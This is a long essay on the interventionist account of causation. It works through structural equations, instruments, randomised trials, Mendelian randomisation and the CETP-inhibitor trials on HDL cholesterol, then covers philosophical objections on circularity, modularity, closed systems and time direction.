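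Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots. Pregnancy can also cause them, and the pill prevents pregnancy. The philosopher Germund Hesslow used this case in 1976 to show that a cause need not make its effect more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pill itself adds 3 clots per 10,000 women, that pregnancy adds 6, and that the pill reduces the chance of pregnancy by 0.5. With X for the pill, Z for pregnancy and Y for the clot risk, the equations (leaving out constants and noise terms) are:

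Z = bX

Y = aX + cZ

Here a = 3, b = −0.5 and c = 6. Substituting the equation for Z into the equation for Y gives Y = (a + bc)X, and a + bc = 3 − 3 = 0. Whenever a = −bc, the effects along the two routes cancel, so no intervention on the pill alone changes the risk of a clot.

Does the pill cause clots, then? Woodward answers by distinguishing several causal claims:

- X is a *total cause* of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y.
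- X is a *direct cause* of Y if it is a parent of Y, so that changing X can change Y even with all the other variables in the model held fixed.
- X is a *contributing cause* of Y along a particular route if changing X would change Y by that route. To test this, we hold fixed variables on the other routes.

In the example, the pill is a direct cause of clots but not a total cause. It is a direct cause because it adds 3 clots per 10,000 among women who are not pregnant (or who are kept from becoming pregnant by another method).

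To test the route through pregnancy, we also need a variable on the other route. Suppose the pill causes clots by raising the level of certain proteins in the blood, and we add this level to the model. If we held the protein level fixed, the pill would reduce clots by 3 per 10,000, because it would still prevent pregnancies. The pill is therefore a contributing cause along both routes. But it is no longer a direct cause in this model, since it makes no difference once we hold both the protein level and pregnancy fixed, just as the grill's knob is not a parent of the flame in a model that includes the gas level.

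Geneticists use combinations of interventions in the same way. Some genes have a backup that becomes active only when the main gene fails. Disabling the main gene leaves the trait unchanged, so a geneticist who stopped there might conclude that the gene has no role in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the standard remedy is to keep the backup inactive and then vary the main gene.

### Hard and soft interventions

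An intervention that satisfies M1 is a *hard* intervention. It cuts X off from its usual causes, as Pearl's do(X = x) does. A *soft* intervention changes X but leaves its usual causes working. Locking a thermostat at 20 degrees is a hard intervention on the setting, while offering a household a discount for turning it down is a soft one.

Many experiments on people are soft, because experimenters can rarely take full control of someone's diet, exercise or blood chemistry. Soft interventions can still reveal causes, provided that they meet the other three conditions. Suppose that Z is a common cause of X and Y, and that I gives X an extra push:

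X = dI + eZ + U

Y = aX + fZ + V

Comparing people with high and low values of X won't give us a, the effect of X on Y, because they also differ in Z. But I is unrelated to Z and to the noise terms, so raising I by one unit raises X by d and Y by a × d on average. Dividing the change in Y by the change in X gives a. Economists and statisticians call I an *instrumental variable*, or instrument.

For example, suppose researchers send letters encouraging exercise to a randomly chosen half of a town. People who get a letter exercise half an hour more per week on average than the others, and their blood pressure is 1 point lower. If the letter works only through exercise, an extra hour of exercise per week lowers blood pressure by 2 points. This calculation assumes that exercise helps everyone equally. If it doesn't, the result describes only the people who exercised more because of the letter.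 If the letter also leads people to eat less salt, it violates M2, and the calculation wrongly attributes the effect of eating less salt to exercise.

In the slipping barometer example, low readings predict storms, but storms are equally common after heads and after tails. This is why we have to compare values of I, here heads and tails, rather than barometer readings.

### Why randomisation helps

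Randomised experiments come close to satisfying Woodward's conditions. A coin toss takes the choice of treatment away from patients and doctors, which is most of what M1 requires. Nothing that affects a patient's health affects the coin, so M3 holds.

M4 holds only approximately in a randomised trial, but it holds more closely as the trial gets larger. Suppose that half of all patients smoke. With 10 patients in each group, the typical gap between the groups' shares of smokers is about 22 percentage points. With 15,000 in each group, it is about 0.6 points. Randomisation also balances causes of the disease that nobody has thought of, and does so more closely in larger trials. This is its great advantage over the adjustment formula, for which researchers must choose and measure the variables.

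Patients sometimes forget their pills, and patients in the other group may get the drug elsewhere, so assignment is a soft intervention on the amount of drug in the body. Researchers usually compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the dummy pill, whether or not they took their pills. If they compared only patients who did, they would lose the benefit of the coin toss, because conscientious patients may be healthier in other ways.

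Randomisation does nothing to secure M2, because assigning a drug by coin toss doesn't stop the drug from having several effects at once. Dummy pills and *blinding* (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets what) remove the side routes that run through people's expectations, but not those that run through the patient's body, which were the main problem in one of the longest disputes in heart medicine.

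### HDL cholesterol: the correlation

High-density lipoproteins (HDL) and low-density lipoproteins (LDL) are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. There is strong evidence that LDL causes heart disease by depositing cholesterol in the walls of arteries. People with a lot of cholesterol in their HDL have fewer heart attacks, so HDL became known as "good" cholesterol.

According to *CANHEART*, each additional standard deviation of HDL cholesterol is associated, in observational data, with 38 percent lower odds of a heart attack (an odds ratio of 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.66). A standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ, is roughly 15 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

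HDL might protect the heart, or it might only indicate risk, as a barometer indicates a coming storm without causing it. Low HDL often accompanies obesity, high blood sugar and high blood pressure, and *Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* cites this clustering as a reason observational studies reveal little about whether HDL is a cause. Researchers can adjust for the traits they measure, but they can't be sure they have measured all the relevant ones.

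### Genes as natural interventions

A child inherits, at random, one of each parent's two copies of a gene. Some variants raise HDL cholesterol, so conception is something like a randomised experiment on HDL levels. Mendelian randomisation uses such variants as instruments.

An inherited variant is a soft intervention, since diet and exercise still affect HDL. It largely satisfies M3, because nothing in a person's later life can influence which variant they inherited. M3 can still fail if one population has both more copies of the variant and a healthier diet, so researchers try to compare people of similar ancestry. M2 is the main worry, because many genes affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy.

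In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant of *LIPG*, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. According to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein*, 2.6 percent of people carried the variant. Their HDL cholesterol was about 0.29 standard deviations higher than other people's, but their LDL and triglycerides (fats in the blood) were no different, so the variant seemed to be a nearly ideal instrument.

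If the observational association were entirely causal, carriers should have had an odds ratio for heart attack of about 0.62 to the power 0.29, or 0.87, which means 13 percent lower odds. *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* recounts that Voight and colleagues compared 20,913 people who had had heart attacks with 95,407 who had not, and found an odds ratio of 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11).

They also combined 14 common variants into a genetic score. A one-standard-deviation increase in HDL cholesterol due to the score gave an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26), which is consistent with no effect but not with 0.62. For LDL, the same method gave an odds ratio of 2.13 per standard deviation, larger than the observational figure of 1.54. So the method could detect a cause, but it did not indicate that HDL was one.

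Larger samples have complicated this. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* covers 122,733 people with coronary artery disease and 424,528 without it, and reports an odds ratio of 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95) for the same *LIPG* variant. This is close to the 0.87 that the observational association predicted, although the outcome is somewhat broader than heart attacks. Voight's sample was too small to show a benefit of this size, though the result was compatible with one.

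The variant also turned out to be a worse instrument than it had seemed. An earlier analysis of 25,012 people had found no significant link between the variant and triglycerides. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* combined several much larger cohorts, including about 370,000 people in the UK Biobank, and found one. Carriers have more triglycerides and more of the particles that transport them, so the side route existed even though the earlier analysis had not detected it.

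The variant's effect on triglyceride-rich particles probably does not explain the newer result. Other genetic evidence suggests that these particles increase the risk of heart disease. If they do, they would hide some of the variant's benefit, not cause it. Still, an enzyme that acts on two kinds of particle may well affect the arteries in other ways. The genetic data support the claim that lower activity of this enzyme protects the heart. They give weaker support to the claim that it does so by raising HDL cholesterol, especially since the 14-variant score, which draws on many genes, showed no clear benefit.

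### The drug trials

Drug companies meanwhile tested HDL more directly, using drugs that block a protein called CETP. This protein moves cholesterol from HDL to the particles that clog arteries, so blocking it raises HDL cholesterol. For the same reason, it usually lowers LDL cholesterol. Five of these drugs reached large trials:

| Drug | Trial | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Cardiovascular events |
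|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib | dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | +29% | −1% | No significant reduction |
| Evacetrapib | ACCELERATE | 12,092 | +135% | −37% | No reduction |
| Anacetrapib | REVEAL | 30,449 | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 9% fewer |
| Obicetrapib | Two trials, pooled | 2,884 | +140% | −38% | 23% fewer (not significant) |

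The cholesterol figures for dalcetrapib are averages over four trials combined in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*. The evacetrapib figures come from *Newer and Emerging LDL-C Lowering Agents and Implications for ASCVD Residual Risk*.

In ILLUMINATE, all the patients took a statin (a standard LDL-lowering drug), and half also took torcetrapib. The investigators stopped the trial early because patients on torcetrapib were 58 percent more likely to die. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Both are side routes, so the trial violated M2. It showed that torcetrapib was harmful, but it could not show that raising HDL was useless, because harm from something else might have outweighed a benefit from HDL. The contraceptive pill example has the same problem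 of opposing routes, but in ILLUMINATE the harm was larger than any benefit.

Nobody knows for certain by which side route torcetrapib caused harm. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose blood pressure rose less, which is evidence against the obvious candidate, blood pressure. The risk of death on torcetrapib was higher for patients with larger falls in potassium, which suggests aldosterone. Neither finding is conclusive, because the trial randomized only who got torcetrapib, not how each patient's body reacted to it. According to the review *Obicetrapib*, torcetrapib's extra effects were due to its chemical structure, and the later drugs don't share them.

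Dalcetrapib comes closest to a clean test because it barely changed LDL, the largest known route other than HDL by which it could have affected events. It raised HDL cholesterol by 29 percent, perhaps 12 mg/dL for a typical patient. If the observational association were causal, that should have cut the odds of an event by about a third, but dalcetrapib did not significantly reduce events. This is evidence against the idea that raising HDL cholesterol by any means protects the heart, at least in patients like those in dal-OUTCOMES, who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency.

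REVEAL was the first large trial to show a benefit from a CETP inhibitor. *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease*, by Bowman, Hopewell and colleagues, compared anacetrapib with a placebo in patients already taking statins. After 4.1 years, 10.8 percent of the patients on anacetrapib had had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8 percent of those on the placebo, according to the limbic's *After 3 strikes a CETP inhibitor finally scores*.

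Anacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 43 mg/dL, nearly three standard deviations. If the observational association were causal, this should have cut the odds of an event by about three quarters. The drug also lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is mostly LDL, by 17 mg/dL. Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, quotes the cardiologist Kausik Ray's rule of thumb that lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL cuts risk by 22 percent. By that rule, a fall of 17 mg/dL should cut it by about 10 percent. The trial found 9 percent, so the fall in LDL could account for the benefit without any contribution from HDL.

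This leaves little of the benefit to attribute to HDL. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* also attributes the drugs' benefits to a fall in apolipoprotein B, a protein on LDL and other artery-clogging particles. The argument assumes that the effects of the two routes add up and that lowering LDL with anacetrapib gives the same benefit as lowering it by the same amount with other drugs. Both assumptions are plausible, but REVEAL did not test them.

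Evacetrapib is an awkward case for this explanation because it lowered LDL by 37 percent, so it should have prevented events too. The usual reply is that its trial, ACCELERATE, followed patients for only a little over two years. This fits REVEAL, where the benefit appeared after three or more years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib Through Lipid Modification* (2017).

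The obicetrapib results fit it less well. *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) reports events in 3.9 percent of patients on the drug and 5.0 percent of those on placebo, with most of the difference appearing in the second half of a single year. But these are small numbers. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups, was 0.77, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.11. That interval is consistent with both the 18 percent reduction that Ray's rule predicts from the drug's effect on LDL and no benefit.

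In the same analysis, patients who reached higher HDL levels had fewer events, but so did patients who reached lower levels of LDL, apolipoprotein B and lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle. Nobody randomly assigned the levels that patients reached, and the drug changed all four at once, so these correlations can't show which of them mattered.

A larger trial of obicetrapib, PREVAIL, has enrolled more than 9,500 patients. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026* gives early 2027 as the expected date for interim results. The results should show whether the drug prevents heart attacks and strokes, but they can't show whether raising HDL prevents them, however many patients take part, because the drug also lowers LDL.

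### Combining imperfect interventions

None of these studies is an ideal intervention on HDL cholesterol, but they are more informative together because their faults differ. Ray points out that lowering LDL by five different pathways has prevented cardiovascular events. Each method may also affect the heart by routes other than LDL, but it would be a strange coincidence if all those routes were protective, since lowering LDL is the only thing the methods have in common.

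HDL has no such record. Torcetrapib raised it and did harm, dalcetrapib raised it without a significant benefit, and anacetrapib raised it enormously but had roughly the benefit expected from its effect on LDL. Drugs based on the vitamin niacin also raised it, and *CANHEART* lists them among the failures. The most reasonable conclusion is that the amount of cholesterol in HDL has little or no effect on heart disease, and that common causes explain most of the observed correlation. Particular ways of changing HDL particles may still help, as the *LIPG* variant may do. "Raising HDL" would then be ambiguous, covering several interventions with different effects.

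Genetic studies and drug trials can also give different results for another reason, as a trial from November 2026 shows. Genetic studies have long indicated that lipoprotein(a) causes heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78 percent on average, but did not significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes and other events among 8,323 patients who already had cardiovascular disease.

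Ray still thinks that lipoprotein(a) is a cause. He suggests that lowering it may help only patients who have even higher levels, have other uncontrolled risk factors, or take the drug for longer. Woodward's theory allows this, since X causes Y if *some* intervention on X changes Y in *some* circumstances. But almost no failed trial could refute a claim that weak, so its defenders need to specify the circumstances and test the drug in them. A person who inherits low lipoprotein(a) has it from birth, while the patients in the trial began treatment after their arteries were diseased. Lifelong low lipoprotein(a) and low lipoprotein(a) from late middle age are different variables, and one may have an effect that the other lacks.

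## Is the definition circular, and how far does it reach?

All four of Woodward's conditions, M1 to M4, contain the word "cause", so the interventionist account of causation already relies on the concept it is meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that critics who called such theories circular understated the problem, because an intervention must cause a change in X and also satisfy several other causal conditions.

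### Defining causes by means of causes

Woodward replies that the conditions for an intervention on X don't include any claim about whether X causes Y. For example, to check that tossing the coin that sets the barometer needle is an intervention, we need to know that the coin controls the needle, and that neither the coin nor anything that influences it affects the weather except through the needle. We don't need to know whether the needle affects storms, so we can find that out by tossing the coin every morning for a year. Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to the circularity objection, because his intervention on X must leave every other mechanism intact, including any mechanism by which X affects Y.

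Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the danger of circularity with an invented conversation. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and knows that they have no common cause. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will go on varying as before. Omar does something that fixes B at 5 and finds that A is now stuck at 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries another method and A varies as before, she says she was right. But she counts an action as an intervention on B only when A behaves as she predicted, so her prediction would have come true even if B caused A.

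Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general result about this. They consider four rules for matching real actions to the interventions in a model, all of which look reasonable:

- An action that produces exactly the results the model predicts for some intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
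- An action that creates correlations the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Anyone who follows all four rules ends up in Sofia's position, and every model that fits the observational data also passes every experimental test. One way out is to drop the rule that whatever behaves like an intervention is one, and count only actions that completely cut a variable off from its usual causes. A result that no such action could produce would then refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that experiments refute causal models only relative to assumptions about which actions carry out which interventions. Scientists often leave these assumptions to protocols and background knowledge.

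Woodward's conditions are assumptions of this kind, and researchers can often check them without looking at the outcome. In the torcetrapib trial, for example, the investigators could measure the drug's side effects without assuming anything about HDL, so they had independent reason to deny that the drug was a clean intervention. But that reason was itself a causal claim, and defending it would take more causal knowledge. Baumgartner and Drouet, whom Jørgensen and colleagues cite, argued in 2013 that interventionism alone can never justify the claim that something is an intervention. Woodward's reply therefore shows that the definition isn't empty, but it doesn't explain how someone with no causal knowledge could acquire any.

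The definition also conflicts with rival theories, so it is not empty. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed theories in which a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous process that carries energy, momentum or something similar. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. No such process connects the gardener to the plant, so on a simple version of these theories the failure to water it is not a cause. Interventionists count it as a cause because watering the plant would have saved it.

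The theories also disagree about *double prevention*, in which one event stops something that would have stopped another. If a vandal cuts the pipe to a sprinkler and the house later burns down, an interventionist counts the cut as a cause of the damage, although no energy travelled from the pipe to the flames. This seems right. Counting omissions as causes creates a problem, because the plant would also have lived if a neighbour had watered it, and few people would say that every neighbour killed it.

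### What the circle costs

Interventionists do not try to explain causation in non-causal terms. Menzies and Price had tried to, arguing that before we have any concept of a cause, we know from experience what it is like to bring one thing about by doing another. They then had to account for causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that produced the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They replied that the plates resemble the models that seismologists do manipulate. But a small model can look like the real thing and still leave out processes that matter only at full scale. The resemblance must therefore be causal, which makes their account circular.

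Luke Glynn suggested in 2013 that we could avoid the circularity by keeping causal models but replacing interventions with the small "miracles" of Lewis's theory, local violations of the laws of nature. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* questions whether anyone could decide where to insert the miracle without causal information. For example, a miracle in the barometer's needle would lower the reading without changing the weather, whereas a miracle in the air pressure would lower the reading and bring a storm. To choose the needle, we seem to need to know already which variable influences which.

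Wolfgang Spohn offers a non-circular theory of causation. According to his *Reply to Jim Woodward's Comments on Wolfgang Spohn's Laws of Belief* (2022), he and Woodward disagree because Woodward's explanations follow the order in which we come to know things, while his own follow the order in which concepts depend on one another. Strandin's *Taking Control* (2020) argues that interventionist ideas can explain why experiments are so informative, but only if we read them as a theory of intervention rather than of causation. That reading would remove the circle but leave the question of what causation is to some other theory.

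Some critics add that something, such as the laws of nature, must make a counterfactual true, and suggest that we explain causation by that instead. For example, if a drug would help patients with a certain disease, there is presumably some biochemical explanation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that we may be unable to describe the biochemistry, or the laws behind it, without further claims about what would happen if things were different.

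### Systems that don't come apart

Pearl's method of replacing one equation while keeping the rest assumes modularity. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that many causal systems lack it. She mainly criticizes a version in which every effect has a cause unique to it, which an experimenter could use to vary that effect and nothing else.

Her example is a toaster. When the toast is done, a heated sensor completes a circuit, which releases a lever. The lever pushes open the rack that holds the toast and breaks the circuit. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement, but no separate cause moves the rack alone, because it is bolted to the lever.

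An obvious reply is that the bolts can be undone. Cartwright answers that the bolts are not among the causes at work in the toaster. They are part of its design, and no general law connects levers with racks independently of some design. Removing the bolts makes a different machine, with different causal laws.

She also thinks that if modularity were universal, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused, or a device sealed so tightly that any attempt to reach one part would disturb all the others. Such devices don't seem impossible the way a perpetual motion machine is, and the steps inside them would look like ordinary causation.

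Daniel Hausman, who has defended modularity with Woodward, notes that the cause we mention is rarely the complete cause. The rack also needs working bolts and a clear path, and the circuit depends on other conditions, so two effects of the lever are unlikely to share all their causes. Cartwright objects that disturbances usually break the link between cause and effect. For example, an experimenter can't use something that jams the rack to put it in any position she likes.

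Woodward doesn't need every effect to have its own special cause. To show that the lever moves the rack, he needs only an intervention on the lever, and anyone can push the lever of a working toaster. It is harder to show that the rack's movement doesn't cause the lever's. While the bolts hold, pushing the rack also moves the lever, so we have to free the rack from the lever, as M1 requires, and that means taking the machine apart. An interventionist can insist that this is a legitimate intervention, but then a claim about which part drives which in this toaster depends partly on what would happen in a toaster built differently. This is a real concession to Cartwright, because rigid connections are common in machines.

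### Is a good test being mistaken for a definition?

Cartwright has another explanation for why people believe in modularity, which she credits to the philosopher Arthur Fine. Modular systems are easy to test, and defenders of modularity may have turned a convenient test into a condition for being a cause. This would be a form of *operationalism*, the view that a concept means no more than the procedure for testing whether it applies.

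Cartwright argues that even the convenience is limited, because researchers can learn from systems that aren't modular. Suppose a treatment lowers patients' pain by 5 points, and the attention they receive with it accounts for 2 of those points. We can subtract the 2 and attribute 3 to the drug. Knowing that a side route has an effect of zero is only a special case of knowing how large its effect is. She thinks trials with dummy pills support her, since researchers produce the same expectations in both groups so that the effects balance, rather than looking for a way to deliver the drug without changing expectations.

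That example is less damaging than it looks. When the trial uses dummy pills, the coin toss that assigns patients to groups does not affect their expectations, so it satisfies M2. The point about subtraction is sound, and interventionists can accept it, because we are still calculating the effect that a clean intervention on the drug would have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia answers the charge of operationalism by explaining that, for interventionists, a causal claim is true or false whenever there is a fact about what would happen under the right intervention, even if nobody can carry out that intervention. Observation alone can also provide evidence for the claim. The sealed device is therefore not a problem, as long as it makes sense to ask what would happen if one of its parts behaved differently.

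The reply works less well against Cartwright's more general complaint that no single test fits all causes. She regards causation as a loose cluster of relations and thinks the right criterion depends on what the causal claim is for. Interventionists rely on one criterion, but they can fairly ask for a clear case where it gives the wrong answer.

Part of the dispute concerned the causal Markov condition, roughly the claim that a variable is probabilistically independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledge that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument for this condition. They restate the argument but set aside much of their disagreement with her about causation and manipulation.

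### Setting a value or finding a way to change it

Interventionists disagree about how possible an intervention has to be. On one view, an intervention sets X to a new value, as Pearl does when he replaces an equation, and it doesn't matter how the change could come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a *setting* intervention and contrasts it with a *possibility-constrained* one, which requires a coherent account of how X could change in a way that satisfies M1 to M4.

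The Moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the Moon. On the setting view, we need only suppose that the pull is different and use Newton's theory to calculate the tides. If the Moon were twice as far away, for example, the force that raises them would be one-eighth as strong. *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2009) describes such a theory as a blueprint for "hypothetical control", because it lets us predict what would happen to the tides if a meteor hit the Moon, even though we can't make that happen.

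The Moon's effect on the tides is harder to account for on the constrained view, because anything massive enough to drag the Moon into another orbit might also pull on the oceans directly, which would violate M2. Perhaps no physically possible process avoids this. Woodward therefore requires only that we can use well-grounded theories to work out what would happen if the Moon alone changed place. Taken literally, this seems to make causes depend on what scientists know, but the Moon surely raised tides before anyone had a theory of gravity. It would be better to require that the true laws, known or unknown, give a definite answer.

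The two views disagree more sharply about species. Suppose we write an equation in which an animal is warm-blooded if it is a kitten and cold-blooded if it is a lizard. Setting the animal to "kitten" changes the result, so being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness on the setting view. But we have no coherent idea of changing a particular lizard into a kitten, so this isn't a causal claim on the constrained view. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin argue that claims about causes that nobody could manipulate even in principle are defective or unclear. They would replace "being a raven causes blackness" with a claim about the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the pigment.

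The claim about genes does seem more informative, because the claim about ravens is ambiguous in the same way as "raising HDL". Many different changes to an animal's biology might count as making it more like a raven, and they would have different effects. That is a reason to prefer the claim about genes, but it doesn't show that the claim about ravens is false.

General relativity provides a test case from physics. Its field equations link two quantities. The *metric* determines distances and durations, and the *stress-energy tensor* describes how energy, momentum and pressure are distributed. We can assign values to the stress-energy, along with suitable initial and boundary conditions, and calculate the metric. On the setting view, then, matter and energy cause the shape of spacetime. But we can't specify the stress-energy without using the metric. Energy density, for instance, is energy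 per unit of volume, and the metric determines volumes. We therefore can't alter one and leave the other alone, as an intervention requires. On the constrained view, the equations describe a lawful connection that isn't causal. (Entangled particles, whose spins a conservation law connects, raise a similar question.)

In 2012 the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger proposed keeping only the setting view, since it avoids difficult questions about possibility. On that view, however, almost any law describes causes. If a calculation from the laws were enough for causation, the future would cause the past, because of the two-way dependence that Russell pointed out.

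### When nothing is left outside

The hardest case for a constrained view is the whole universe. Suppose someone says that the state of the universe today causes its state tomorrow. An intervention would have to come from something that isn't part of today's state, and there is no such thing. Pearl accepts that if a model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". In practice, scientists study a piece of the universe and treat the rest as background, and Pearl thinks this division gives us causes and effects.

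Pearl illustrates the idea with a drawing by Descartes of a person whose eye follows a hand. If we study the hand and the light, the hand's movement changes the angle of the light ray, but if we study the brain, the light ray makes the hand move. He concludes that "the way we carve up the universe" determines which is cause and which is effect. The example doesn't quite support this, because the two claims concern different moments in a loop. The hand affects the light, and the light then affects what the hand does next, so both claims can be true whichever part we study.

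In 2007 Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock each used Pearl's remark to answer Russell. They wanted to explain how there could be causes in biology or economics but none in fundamental physics. Reutlinger, in *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?*, calls this the open-systems argument and sets it out in steps:

1. Interventionism is true.
2. If so, causal claims are true or false only of systems that something outside them could intervene on.
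3. Causal claims are therefore neither true nor false of closed systems.

On this picture, fundamental physics describes the whole universe, which is closed, while the other sciences describe small, open parts of it. Russell would then be right that fundamental physics has no place for causes, but causal claims about storms and smoking could still be true.

Reutlinger thinks the argument fails. One of his objections is that Woodward requires only that interventions be *logically* possible. Consider a closed universe of particles that obey Newton's laws. We can suppose without contradiction that it contained one more particle, which bumped into another and changed its velocity, and use the laws to calculate what would follow. A defender of the argument might reply that a universe with an extra particle would be a different universe. But we can still ask what would happen in it, and most interventionists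 would rather not rest their theory on claims about what is essential to a universe.

He also objects that the argument assumes what it should explain. An open system is one that outside causes could influence, and interventionists take for granted that these influences affect only what comes later. But an answer to Russell has to explain this fact about causes, among others.

An example shows what happens if we drop that assumption. A particle moves along a line at a steady 2 metres per second, passing the zero mark at noon and the 10-metre mark five seconds later. Suppose it had been moving at 3 metres per second as it passed the 10-metre mark. Calculating forwards, it would have been at 13 metres one second later instead of 12, and calculating backwards, it would have been at −5 metres at noon instead of zero. Newton's laws support both calculations equally. We treat the first result as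 an effect of the change and dismiss the second only because we assume that an intervention doesn't change the past. Reutlinger adapts this point from Adam Elga's criticism of Lewis, and concludes that the mere possibility of intervening doesn't explain why causes come first.

These objections succeed against the open-systems argument as an explanation of causal direction. They do less to weaken Pearl's practical point that someone who wants to learn about a system by experiment has to act on it from outside. Reutlinger grants that point and denies only that a claim about experimental method settles what makes causal claims true.

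### A total view and a divided one

Physicists constantly use their most basic theories to describe parts of the world, although the open-systems argument treats fundamental physics as a science of closed systems. In a first course on planetary motion, students calculate a planet's path by treating the Sun's pull as given from outside, and later they include the Sun's own motion. Whether the Sun is inside or outside the system depends on how they treat the problem, not on anything about the Sun.

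Myrvold, in *Perspective Duality as a Physical Requirement*, proposes that a good fundamental theory should let us describe everything at once, and also describe a part while treating some influences on it as given. The two descriptions should be consistent, so that including the experimenter's equipment in the model doesn't contradict what we learned by leaving it out. Myrvold doesn't claim to prove that every theory must meet this requirement, but he thinks that without it we would lose both causal reasoning and statistical hypothesis testing, since a test assumes that the choice of treatment is independent of the system under study.

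Deterministic laws create an obstacle for a divided view. Suppose Bob sends Alice one of two signals. On this view, we compare two histories that are identical until Bob chooses and differ afterwards. But if the laws fix the whole past and future from any one moment, no two exact histories can be identical up to some moment and then differ. A different choice by Bob would require a different past, as Russell had said of our wishes.

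Myrvold's solution is that we never know or need the exact state. Two histories can be almost identical up to a certain moment and then diverge widely, because some systems magnify tiny differences. The result of a coin toss, for example, depends on details far too small for anyone to measure beforehand, so at the level we can observe, the world before heads looks just like the world before tails. The physicist John Bell called such devices "forgetting machines". In principle the result preserves some information about the earlier state, such as whether the millionth decimal of some quantity was odd or even, but that information is very unlikely to matter for anything else. This is why a coin toss can serve as an intervention even though it obeys the same laws as everything else.

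The solution answers the worry that a complete physics would leave no room for interventions, but it doesn't explain why we compare histories that share a past. Time-reversal invariant laws also allow each pair of diverging histories to run backwards, as a pair that differ widely at first and become almost identical later. If we compared histories that shared a future instead, the differences between them would lie in the past.

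Myrvold's own example from electromagnetism involves the same choice. To find the effect of a current in an antenna, physicists compare the electromagnetic field with and without the current. The equations have *retarded* solutions, in which the field depends on what the current did earlier, and *advanced* ones, in which it depends on what the current will do later. Physicists commonly reject the advanced solutions as unphysical, and textbooks often justify this by appealing to causality. Treating the antenna as something outside the field lets physicists ask what the current causes, but the effects come later than the current because physicists have already chosen the retarded solutions.

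## Where the framework assumes a direction in time

Intervening on a variable X in a structural causal model involves the same kind of choice as keeping only the retarded solutions in physics. We cut X's ties to the variables that influence it and keep its ties to the variables it influences. If causes come first, this means ignoring every correlation between X and earlier variables while relying on its correlations with later ones. Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, points out that the correlations don't imply this rule. Given the same correlations, we could instead cut the later ties and keep the earlier ones.

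People sometimes reason by holding a present fact fixed and supposing that the past was different. In an example based on one of Rovelli's, two people come home, and one remarks that the light is on. The other says, "I've just switched it on." The first could answer, "If you hadn't, we must have left it on when we went out." But nobody concludes that flipping the switch affects what happened when they went out.

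### A body that moves two units at a time

Suppose a body moves up two units per step, so that its positions at three successive moments are 0, 2 and 4. From any one position, this law gives the other two. Now we set the middle position to 3. What happens to the others depends on what we keep:

| What we keep | Positions | Breaks in the law |
|---|---|---|
| The first position | 0, 3, 5 | One, in the first step |
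| The last position | 1, 3, 4 | One, in the second step |
| Both | 0, 3, 4 | Two |
| Neither | 1, 3, 5 | None |

Interventionists choose 0, 3, 5, which keeps the past unchanged and follows the law afterwards. The mirror image, 1, 3, 4, keeps the future unchanged and follows the law beforehand. Each breaks the law once, so we can't use the law to choose between them. Choosing the sequence with the fewest breaks would lead us to 1, 3, 5, which has none but changes both the past and the future, as in Russell's remark about our wishes.

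Writing the law as structural equations doesn't help, because we can do it in two ways:

Middle = First + 2, Last = Middle + 2

Middle = Last − 2, First = Middle − 2

Both pairs of equations have the same solutions, but they give different results if we replace the equation for the middle position with Middle = 3. The first, middle and last positions are then 0, 3, 5 under the first pair and 1, 3, 4 under the second. Adding random jolts to each step does not necessarily distinguish the pairs, since in both versions the middle position screens off the first from the last.

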